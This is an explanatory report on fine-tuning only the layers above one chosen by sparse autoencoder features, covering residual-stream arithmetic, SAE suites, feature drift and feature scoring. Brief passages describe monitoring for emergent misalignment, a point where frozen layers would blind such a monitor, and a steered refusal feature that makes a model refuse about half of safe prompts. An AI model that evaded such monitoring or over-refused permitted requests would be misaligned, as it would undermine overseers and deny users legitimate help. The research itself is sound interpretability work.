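# Restricting fine-tuning to layers chosen by sparse autoencoder features

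## Layers, sparse autoencoder features and partial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, on a smaller set of examples or against a reward, to change its behaviour. This training can usually change any layer of the model. In a handful of studies, mostly from 2026, researchers have restricted it to certain layers, chosen partly by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity at one layer into many separate features, and people can often identify what a feature responds to, such as a language or a topic. Some of these researchers wanted a measurement inside the model that training could not disturb, while others hoped to improve one skill without harming the rest.

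### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers, and its vectors are 2,048 numbers long.

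Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector for each token as the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. The stream does no computing of its own; it is just the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Write h₀ for the token vectors at the start, h₁ for the stream after layer 1, and F₁ for whatever layer 1 computes. Then

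h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀)

h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁)

and so on up the stack, so that after layer 12

h₁₂ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F₁₂(h₁₁).

No layer above 12 appears in that sum. Layers 13 to 24 build on h₁₂ but cannot change it. Retraining layer 20, for example, leaves the output of layer 12 unchanged for the same text. This is why freezing the lower layers keeps features read at layer 12 fixed.

This holds only when the text is the same. When a model generates text, it feeds each new token back in at the first layer. A change at layer 20 can alter the next token, and layer 12 then processes different text.

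### What a sparse autoencoder measures

A single number in the residual stream rarely means anything on its own. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than its vectors have entries, by giving each concept a direction of its own and relying on only a few being present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define one with an encoder and a decoder, which in slightly simplified notation are

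f(x) = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c.

Here x is the model's activation vector for one token at one layer. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn it into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), and the function σ sets most of that list to zero. The decoder matrix D and the offset c then build x̂, an approximation of x, from the few entries that are left. Training adjusts the SAE's matrices and offsets, and leaves the language model alone, so as to make this loss small:

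loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of f(x), and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, a network whose f(x) has more entries than x could copy x to its output without learning anything interesting.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older version, which penalises the total size of the entries instead of their number, and a "TopK" version, which keeps the K largest entries, zeroes the others, and trains on reconstruction error alone. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) uses TopK. Its SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B turn 2,048 numbers into 32,768 entries and keep 50 or 100 of them, so at most about 0.3% of the dictionary is active on any token.

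Each entry is a feature. It has an activation on every token, usually zero, and a decoder direction, which is its column of D. When the feature is active, the SAE adds that column, multiplied by the activation, to its reconstruction. The activations show which texts the feature responds to, and the decoder direction shows where the feature lies in the residual stream. Researchers can also use this direction to steer the model, adding or removing it while the model runs, without any training. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese. The team ranked the features by activation on the bad response, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it during generation, after which the answer stayed in English.

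### Where the labels come from

SAE training produces features without labels. Because each layer has tens of thousands of them, another language model generally does the labelling afterwards. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. Researchers give the labelling model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask it to name what the active texts share. To check the label, a language model then marks which texts in a set contain the named concept, and researchers compare the marks with the feature's real activations. One feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" is active on English passages about Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases about the empire of the East.

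Other researchers start with a concept instead, collect texts with and without it, and look for the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets. This method only finds features for a behaviour the researcher already has in mind.

Labels based on the texts that activate a feature are guesses about what the feature represents. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that earlier work has found in them. Some labels are too broad, miss the meaning, fail to distinguish similar features, or omit the feature's effect on the model's output. The last fault is probably the most troublesome for fine-tuning. A feature can respond to flattery in the text without doing much to make the model flatter anyone, so a researcher who uses its label to choose a layer may miss the layer where the model produces flattery.

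### Public suites

Each SAE is specific to one layer of one model. A full set is expensive to train, so most researchers use a published set and can choose only among the layers it covers. According to He and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the middle layer, and those for GPT-4 covered a single layer about five-sixths of the way up, so neither set allows a choice of layer. The newer suites cover every layer.

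| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 at five sizes, 270 million to 27 billion parameters, base and chat versions | All | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope, from He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | All 32 | About 32,000 or 128,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base versions | All, from 24 to 64 depending on the model | About 32,000 to 128,000 |

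No model in the table has more than 35 billion parameters. Outside the Gemma family, few SAEs are available for chat models. *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of this gap with SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

The suites also shape experiments in smaller ways. Gemma Scope 2 offers the largest choice of SAEs at four depths per model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way up. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, the same layers Meng and colleagues used in their experiments on that model. Layer numbering also varies. McDougall and colleagues count the first layer as 0 and *Qwen-Scope* lists it as 1, so "layer 12" may mean different depths in different papers.

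### Fine-tuning, adapters and frozen layers

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a simple variant that updates some layers and freezes the others, and its baselines include a version of GPT-2 in which only the last two layers were trained. So training only the top of a model is much older than the SAE work. SAEs add a reason for choosing where to divide the trained layers from the frozen ones.

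The main subject of that paper was a cheaper way to train, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, and most of the studies of SAE-chosen layers use it. Take a weight matrix W₀ in the model. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 2,048 by 2,048, it has 4,194,304 entries. A rank-16 adapter consists of a 2,048 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 2,048 matrix A, which together have 65,536 entries, one sixty-fourth as many as W₀. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged. After training, the trainer can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the model then runs as fast as it did before. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, while *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, describes LoRA as adding them to every linear layer, including those in the MLP.

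In this report, a frozen layer has no adapter and no other trainable weights. LoRA freezes the original matrices throughout the model, but training still changes what a layer with an adapter computes, because BA is part of the calculation. Training that can change every layer therefore counts as full-layer fine-tuning, even if only small adapters are trained.

### The procedure, and a different one that resembles it

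Put together, the basic procedure has four steps.

1. Find features. The researcher runs SAEs over relevant texts and keeps the features that go with the behaviour of interest.
2. Select a layer, L, at whose output to read those features.
3. Train above it. Layers up to and including L stay frozen, and only the layers after L can change.
4. Test behaviour, by comparing the model's outputs before and after, and preferably also against a copy that had full-layer fine-tuning on the same data.

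Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained the base version of Qwen3.5-2B on arithmetic word problems, with a reward for correct answers, and took their features from the SAE at layer 12. Without using labels, they ranked features by how strongly each one's activation correlated with the reward before training, checked the ranking on separate data, and discarded any feature active in fewer than 10% of samples. They kept five features associated with high reward, five associated with low reward, and five with almost no relation to it. They then put LoRA adapters only on the layers after 12. They started with a layer and looked for features in it, rather than using features to choose the layer, because they wanted to watch the features during training.

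Meng and colleagues also split the model at a single layer, but to train it to describe SAE features in words. They added a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at the output of the selected layer, froze that layer and everything below it, and trained the layers above to produce the feature's description. Freezing made sense because the decoder directions apply to the residual stream that the original lower layers produce.

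Researchers can also use SAEs to select layers after fine-tuning. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a 34-layer Gemma 3 chat model better at mathematics. They fine-tuned all the layers with rank-16 adapters on 3,865 number theory problems, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a task vector, the difference made by training. Next, they used SAEs to score each layer by how selectively its most specialised feature responded to number theory compared with other subjects. Fourteen layers passed the threshold, with the strongest scores at layers 14 to 17 and 30 to 32. They added the task vector, scaled by 0.8, to those 14 layers and left the other 20 with their original weights.

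Both approaches restrict which layers end up different, but they are quite different interventions, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Soubki and colleagues trained the layers above 12 on top of the same lower layers that the finished model uses. In the Gemma model, the update for layer 30 was learned alongside changes to 20 other layers, and the team then discarded those changes. The edited model is therefore a combination of weights that no training run produced or tested.

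SAE features at layer 12 of the Qwen model have the same activations on the same text before and after training. Activations at layer 30 of the edited Gemma model may change, because the residual stream has passed through altered earlier layers. The score used to select layer 30 therefore describes the model before the edit. Training above one selected layer requires only one SAE, while scoring all 34 layers requires one for each layer, which was practical for Lei and colleagues only because Gemma Scope 2 already existed.

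## What freezing the lower layers guarantees, and why researchers want it

Training only the layers above a selected layer L guarantees that, on any fixed text, every SAE feature at L has exactly the same activation as before training. Researchers also hope for benefits that this does not guarantee, such as fewer side effects.

### The argument

As the sum for layer 12 showed, the residual stream after layer L depends only on the token vectors and the weights of layers 1 to L. This is still true with attention, because when layer 5 draws on earlier tokens, it uses layer 4's output at those tokens, which depends only on the token vectors and the weights of layers 1 to 4. The weights of layers 1 to L and of the SAE are all frozen, so nothing that goes into a reading at L changes.

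Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define a quantity that makes this easy to state. The drift of a feature is the average size of the change in its activation over a fixed set of texts:

drift = average of |activation after training − activation before training|.

Training only the layers above L causes exactly zero drift in every feature at L, on any text. Any other measurement of the residual stream at L or below also stays the same, whether or not it uses an SAE.

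The guarantee also requires freezing the token vectors. Some models use the same matrix to look up token vectors and to produce the final probabilities. In such a model, training the output matrix changes the token vectors, so the guarantee fails even though layers 1 to L have not changed.

### What can still change

Training may change what the model writes, which can change a feature's average activation over the model's own outputs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on answers that show their working and 0 on answers that do not. If training raises the share of answers that show their working from a quarter to three quarters, the average rises from 1 to 3, although the feature's activation on any given answer stays the same. Soubki and colleagues put adapters only above layer 12, so any change in a feature's average had to come from a change in which answers the model gave. This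 simplified the equation they were testing, the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

Training can also change how the layers above L use the feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on some prompt, and the upper layers multiply it by 2 and add the result, 6, to the model's score for answering "yes". If training changes the multiplier from 2 to −1, the feature's activation is still 3, but it now contributes −3. The score for "yes" falls by 9, and because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, the odds of "yes" against any word whose score stayed the same fall by a factor of about 8,100. An SAE at L would show no difference. Real upper layers do more than apply a single multiplier, but nothing in them rules out a reversal like this.

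Something similar has happened in a real model. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try another route, which researchers call backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions, averaged its layer-10 activations at tokens shortly before a backtrack, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more. The base model did not backtrack more when they added either this direction or the matching one from the reasoning model's activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The base model apparently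 had much the same direction already, but did not use it to backtrack.

This result comes from one model. The direction was computed from averages, not taken from an SAE, and the fine-tuning did not freeze the lower layers. Ward and colleagues also found the direction in many places where no backtracking followed. So fine-tuning can give an existing direction a new effect, but we don't know whether training only the upper layers would have produced that effect.

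Similarly, a feature label stays as accurate as it was if it describes the texts on which the feature is active, but it may become false if it describes what the feature makes the model do. This is because training changes the layers that produce that effect.

The guarantee is a drawback for some kinds of monitoring. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares several warning signals for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. For one signal, the researchers averaged a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint, passed the average through a frozen SAE with 256 features, and used the change in the output since the start of training to predict how misaligned the model had become. If they had frozen every layer up to the one they measured, that change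 would have been zero at every checkpoint, even if the model became misaligned.

### What researchers hope to gain

Soubki and colleagues wanted a consistent way to measure features during fine-tuning, and the guarantee gives them one. In ordinary fine-tuning, a feature's reading may fall because the model writes about the concept less, or because the model now represents it in a slightly different direction that the old SAE misses. A researcher cannot tell which from the lower reading alone. Freezing the layers up to L rules out the second explanation, though Soubki and colleagues concede that freezing them may be impractical in realistic training runs.

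A related aim is to keep the SAE's whole dictionary valid, so that nobody has to train a new one. The guarantee secures this on fixed texts, because the reconstruction error and the number of active features per token stay the same. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) relied on this guarantee in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse, and they wanted to reduce that effect. They inserted a frozen SAE after one layer of a Gemma 2 model and trained LoRA adapters to bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original ones. This removed 30% to 55% of the added prediction loss.

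Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE in this experiment. In the SAEs they used, each feature switches on when its input passes a learned threshold, so changes in earlier layers could have pushed more features over their thresholds and made the SAE less sparse. With TopK SAEs, which always keep a set number of features active, they could adapt all the layers.

Neither result ensures that the SAE works well on unfamiliar text. If fine-tuning leads a model to write in a style that was rare in the SAE's training data, the SAE may reconstruct the activations badly. It would reconstruct the original model's activations on the same text just as badly.

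Training also takes less computation, for reasons that have little to do with features. The calculation of weight changes runs backwards from the output and can stop at L. If the dataset is fixed, researchers can also compute the activations at L once and reuse them on later passes, because they never change. This second saving mostly disappears in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new text.

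The hope for fewer side effects is less well supported. Every answer the model gives passes through the layers above L, so training them can damage any skill. Ning and colleagues treat any change of features on texts from earlier tasks as potential forgetting. This measure is sensible when training updates the whole model, but with the layers up to L frozen, it would be zero at L even if the model had forgotten everything. Intact lower layers may well make damage less likely, since the information a skill needs is still present at L, but only tests of the model's behaviour can establish that the skill has survived.

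The last aim is to change how the model uses a concept without changing how it detects the concept. With the lower layers frozen, a model that detected flattery in a text at layer L before training detects it identically afterwards, so any difference in its response comes from the layers above. But training can change more than the model's response to flattery. The upper layers receive the entire residual stream, including thousands of other features and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and training can change how they use any of it. They can also build new features. Choosing L by a flattery feature determines which layers are trained, but what the model learns still depends on the data or the reward.

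### Feature drift under ordinary fine-tuning

How useful freezing is depends on how much features change without it. In 2024 they seemed to change little. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reports that SAEs trained on a base model also reconstruct the activations of its chat version well. It suggests that fine-tuning may mostly re-weight features the base model already has, and add some chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, for a small Gemma 2 model, replacing activations with the base SAE's reconstruction added 0.863 to the base model's prediction loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, so the SAE was only slightly worse on the chat model.

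Other experiments that year found transfer in Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not in the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights. OpenAI's researchers relied on such transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, then applied it to conversations with versions that had been trained further.

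An SAE can reconstruct an activation well from a partly different set of features, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features stayed the same. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the evidence for language models is indirect. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of variation that the original SAE failed to explain rose from 0.22 to 1.28, where anything above 1 is worse than a reconstruction of all zeros, and only 19% of the original features survived. With an added penalty for moving the model's final image representations, the unexplained share stayed at 0.23, which alone would suggest that little had changed, but only 67% of the features survived.

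Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for the same gap in a language model. Chopra took the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, and fine-tuned all its weights separately on four tasks: logical inference (the MultiNLI dataset), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had only 50. Chopra then compared activations on held-out examples before and after training, first as raw vectors and then as lists of feature activations from an unchanged SAE with about 262,000 features. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training:

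| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

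The features changed much more than the raw vectors, and in every task they changed most at layer 22. Freezing the model up to layer 13 would have made all the figures for layers 7 and 13 exactly 1, without determining those for layer 22.

The contrast is a little less surprising than Chopra suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% of its length. That is enough to switch off features that were just above their thresholds and switch on others that were just below. Chopra did not compare the effect with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from what the model learned.

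Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, has most of its effect in early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. To get these counts, Chopra split the change in activations into its main directions, shifted the original activations along each one, and flagged the directions that switched unusually many features on or off. Each flagged direction contributed its ten most frequently switched features, so the counts come from three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, in a single model. By the similarities in the table, safety training also changed layer 22 the most. The evidence is too weak to justify choosing a low L for safety training.

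Chopra also found that features related to computer code made up 25% of the disrupted features at layer 22 after arithmetic training and 40% after training on logical inference, though neither task involves code. These percentages represent only five and four features, respectively, so the exact shares mean little. But if such side effects do occur in the upper layers, freezing the lower ones will not prevent them.

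Drift is uneven across the dictionary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of mathematical reasoning examples and found that the 100 most changed features at layer 25 accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random features left it mostly intact. Random features are a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on any given text and zeroing an inactive feature does nothing. Still, the result fits the idea that fine-tuning works largely through features related to the task, although 75% of the change lay outside the top 100.

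Prasanth K (2026) argues in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that SAEs trained on a base model may fail to capture the drift that LoRA causes. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of four ranks on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction-following examples, and subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones. The base model's SAE reconstructed these differences with an error larger than the differences themselves at all six layers and all four ranks. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors 46% to 86% lower.

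But the base SAE was trained on full activations, and nobody auditing a model would give it only the differences. Its failure on the differences is little evidence of how well it works on the adapted model's full activations, which stayed very similar to the original ones.

Prasanth K also compared the decoder directions of the new SAEs with those of the base SAE. The cosine similarity between each new feature and its closest match among 16,384 base features averaged 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above the roughly zero expected by chance. Zero is the expected value for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.066. The measured value is therefore close to what unrelated directions would give.

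The adapters may have used new directions, or the new SAEs may have learned few meaningful ones. The second possibility is serious because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE's loss can level off early while its decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. Prasanth K also acknowledges that the study did not compare two SAEs trained independently on the base model, and that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Because the adapters did not visibly change behaviour, the study cannot show that an SAE misses important changes.

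Chopra's measurements are the more useful ones for deciding where to freeze, and they suggest a trade-off. Freezing Gemma 3 1B up to layer 7 would leave 18 layers to train, but the features at layer 7 drifted fairly little anyway. Freezing it up to layer 22 would remove the largest drift in the table but leave only three layers to train.

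## Choosing the features and the layer

To choose features, researchers collect texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and score every SAE feature on how closely its activation tracks that difference. They then check the highest-scoring features on new texts and steer with them to see whether they affect the model's output. Researchers can choose the layer by repeating this process at several layers and comparing the results. In published studies, they often skip some of these steps, and some choose a layer before examining any features.

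### Contrasting texts

Ideally the two sets of texts differ in only one respect. This is easy to arrange for languages, because a translation keeps the meaning. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) used 500 sentences, each written in every language being studied. So a feature that was more active on the Thai versions probably responded to Thai and not to the subject of the sentences.

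Most behaviours are harder to isolate. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, looked for features of topic, sentiment and style in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They compared sports news with business news to find topic features, and formal with informal text to find style features. In MDLM, a small model with 12 layers, one feature that promotes words such as "Securities", "regulatory" and "commercial" ranked among the top three for both business news and formal style. Business writing is usually formal, so neither contrast could separate the two, and anyone who picked this feature to study formality would partly be studying business.

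### Three scores

Write a(A) for a feature's average activation on the target texts and a(B) for its average on the other texts. The simplest score is the difference:

difference = a(A) − a(B).

Wang and Koehn averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each sentence and then over the sentences, and used the average of all the other languages as a(B). They kept the three features with the largest differences in either direction.

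This score favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 20.6 on the target texts and 20.0 elsewhere gets the same score as one that averages 0.8 and 0.2. It also makes layers hard to compare, because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer in later layers, and feature activations tend to grow with them. Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems by dividing the difference by the feature's typical spread, which gives a standard statistic called Cohen's d:

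d = (a(A) − a(B)) / √((variance on A + variance on B) / 2).

A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. At layer 7 of MDLM, the best feature for sports had a d of 0.60, while the best for positive sentiment had only 0.17. At 0.17 the two sets of activations overlap almost completely, so no single feature at that layer detected positive sentiment well.

Lei and colleagues used a ratio in place of a difference, and turned it into a score for the whole layer:

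specificity = a(A) / (a(B) + 0.000001)

layer score = the largest specificity of any feature in the layer.

The small constant prevents division by zero. They took the largest value, instead of counting features above some level, because they considered a layer with one feature at 10 more relevant to the subject than a layer with twenty features at 1.5. They selected layers that scored at least 4.

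The ratio ignores how active a feature is. A feature that averages 0.8 on number theory and 0.2 on other mathematics has a specificity of 4, just enough to select its layer. Another that averages 0.004 on number theory and 0.0004 elsewhere has a specificity of about 10. It would give its layer a much higher score, even though it is barely active and its average may come from a few tokens in a single problem. A feature that is never active on the other texts reaches 4 with an average of only 0.000004 on the target texts.

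Such features can't have determined the result for every layer in Gemma 3, since no feature reached 3.5 in half of the 34 layers. They may have been rare in this data, or the team may have removed them first. But the formula doesn't exclude them, so anyone who reuses it should also require a minimum activity level, as Soubki and colleagues did in their ranking.

The choice of layers also depends heavily on the threshold. Seventeen layers pass at 3.5, fourteen at 4 and eleven at 4.5. Layers 14 and 15, from one of the two strongest groups, fail at 4.5. The score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of features. The team mainly used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. With the 262,000-feature SAEs for the same model, a threshold of 4 would probably select more layers.

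The third score is a correlation with an outcome, and it does not need two prepared sets of texts. The model answers some questions, and the researcher compares each feature's activation on an answer, s, with a number r that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

ρ = covariance(s, r) / (standard deviation of s × standard deviation of r).

For s, Soubki and colleagues took the feature's highest activation on any token of the answer. This suits reinforcement learning, where the same r serves as the reward. But a feature can correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them. For example, a feature that is active on simple sums will be active when the model is right, because simple sums are easy. Taking the highest activation also gives each feature more chances to reach a high value in a long answer, so a feature could correlate with wrong answers just because they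 tend to be longer.

### Ruling out chance

An SAE has so many features that some will correlate with any outcome by chance. If a feature is unrelated to correctness, its measured correlation with correctness over 150 independent answers will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√149, or about 0.08. Among 32,768 such features, the largest correlation will typically be about four standard deviations from zero, or roughly 0.3, so the top-ranked features would look convincing even if no feature had any connection with correct answers.

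The usual remedy is to rank the features on one half of the data and measure the best ones again on the other half. Features that ranked highly by luck score closer to zero the second time. Soubki and colleagues set aside 300 questions for this, 150 in each half, and sampled eight answers to each question, for up to 1,200 answers per half.

Eight answers to the same question resemble one another, so 1,200 answers carry less information than 1,200 independent ones. In the first half, the five features most associated with correct answers had correlations of 0.25 to 0.27. Luck would produce a maximum correlation of only about 0.12 if the answers were fully independent, but it could produce 0.3 if they were worth no more than 150 independent answers.

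The same five features had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 in the second half of the questions, which played no part in choosing them. The five features most associated with wrong answers had correlations between −0.37 and −0.40 in the first half and between −0.34 and −0.37 in the second. So these features do correlate with right and wrong answers in this model. The team formally required only that a feature's correlation have the same sign in both halves, which an unrelated feature would satisfy half the time. The sizes of the correlations are therefore much better evidence than passing this test.

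Control features later help a researcher check whether a change during training is related to the reward. Soubki and colleagues picked the five candidates whose correlations were closest to zero in the second half, so the correlations they report for these features, all below 0.0005, result from this selection and are not separate confirmation.

The two halves must not share material. *ESSI* (2026), which concerns SAE features of images, divides its data by image, because the check would be too easy if patches of the same photograph appeared in both halves. The equivalent for language models is to divide by question, as Soubki and colleagues did. *ESSI* also uses the held-out data to decide how many features to keep. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a concept is present, and keeps the smallest set of features whose probe is at least 95%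 as accurate as a probe trained on all the features. It does not propose a method for choosing a layer.

### Testing for an effect

A feature can pass all these checks and still have little influence on what the model does. Steering tests this directly. With w as the feature's decoder direction and α as the strength, the researcher replaces the residual stream x at some layer with

x + αw

and looks at whether the output changes as the label suggests.

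*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* tests refusal in this way. To find candidates, the team ran two Qwen3 chat models on a refusal of a request for hacking instructions, and kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal. They tried each one and chose the most effective. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts meant to expose excessive refusal, these were the shares of prompts that the 4-billion-parameter model refused:

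| Steering | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| Chosen feature | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| Random feature | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The chosen feature clearly promotes refusal, including refusal of harmless requests. The random feature is of limited use as a comparison because it nearly abolished refusal, which the team attributes to general disruption. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a garbled answer would usually count as compliance. A better control would be a random feature at a strength that leaves the model coherent.

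Steering results also depend on how researchers pick the feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, without using the texts that activate the feature. The features with the largest change in either direction became the candidates for steering. Steering scores with features chosen this way were on average about 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method, which also relied on effects on output.

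### Comparing layers

In the refusal study, the team chose the layer with an older method that needs no SAE. At every layer, they subtracted the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They kept only directions that caused some refusal of harmless prompts when added and barely changed the model's other predictions when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words of a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they picked the direction whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. It came from layer 18 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and layer 19 in the 4-billion one. They began to use the SAE at that layer only after choosing it this way.

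Zhou and colleagues used a fuller procedure with four stages. They first trained linear probes at every layer to detect sentiment and topic. They then trained SAEs at the layers that looked promising, found the features with the largest Cohen's d, and steered with the top 50 features per layer in different groups of three layers. They treated the steering stage as decisive.

The table shows their results for sentiment in two models, MDLM and SEDD, which have the same architecture and training data but different training losses. The steering effect is the percentage of positive texts when steering towards positive sentiment minus the percentage when steering away from it, in percentage points.

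| Model | Layers | Probe accuracy | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 |
| MDLM | 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 78.6–81.3% | 38.8 |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 81.8–82.4% | 90.8 |

In MDLM, steering worked best slightly below the layers where probes were most accurate. Zhou and colleagues explain this by the number of layers left to amplify the change. But SEDD, a very similar model, has just as many layers above layers 5 to 7, and steering at those layers was less than half as effective as steering higher up. So the best layers for steering MDLM were poor ones for SEDD. MDLM's probe accuracies also differ by at most two points across the table, which makes them a weak basis for ranking its layers.

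The probes helped even less in the larger models. Sentiment probes for DREAM, which has 28 layers, reached 97.6% at layer 13 and stayed between 97.6% and 98.2% at every later layer measured. In the 32-layer LLaDA, the features with the largest Cohen's d were at layer 14, but steering had its largest effect at layer 26.

The best layer for steering a model is sometimes also the layer where a probe is most accurate. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a model to steer Gemma-2-2B, through its SAE features, towards answers people preferred. Among layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, training worked best at layer 12, and a linear probe was also most accurate there at separating preferred from rejected answers. The probe took far less computation than four training runs, but with only four layers to choose from, the match could easily be luck.

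Wang and Koehn's results make it hard to pick a single best layer. They steered Gemma-3-12B-it towards the language of the question at each of its 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, and measured accuracy on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two possible answers. Steering at layer 6 raised average accuracy by 13.9 points and at layer 47 by 13.4, a difference of four or five answers across 100 validation questions in each of nine languages. They used layer 47 because the rule of choosing the last layer carries over to models of any depth.

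The two gains may have different causes. After layer 47, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into scores for the next token. Adding the same direction there for every question in a language shifts the balance between the two answer labels by a fixed amount. This can correct a bias towards one label, but it cannot improve the model's reasoning about a particular question. Unsteered accuracy on the test questions averaged 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, as a strong bias towards one label would produce. A direction added at layer 6 passes through 41 more layers, so it could do much more than shift that balance. Equal scores on a steering test therefore do not mean that two layers play similar roles.

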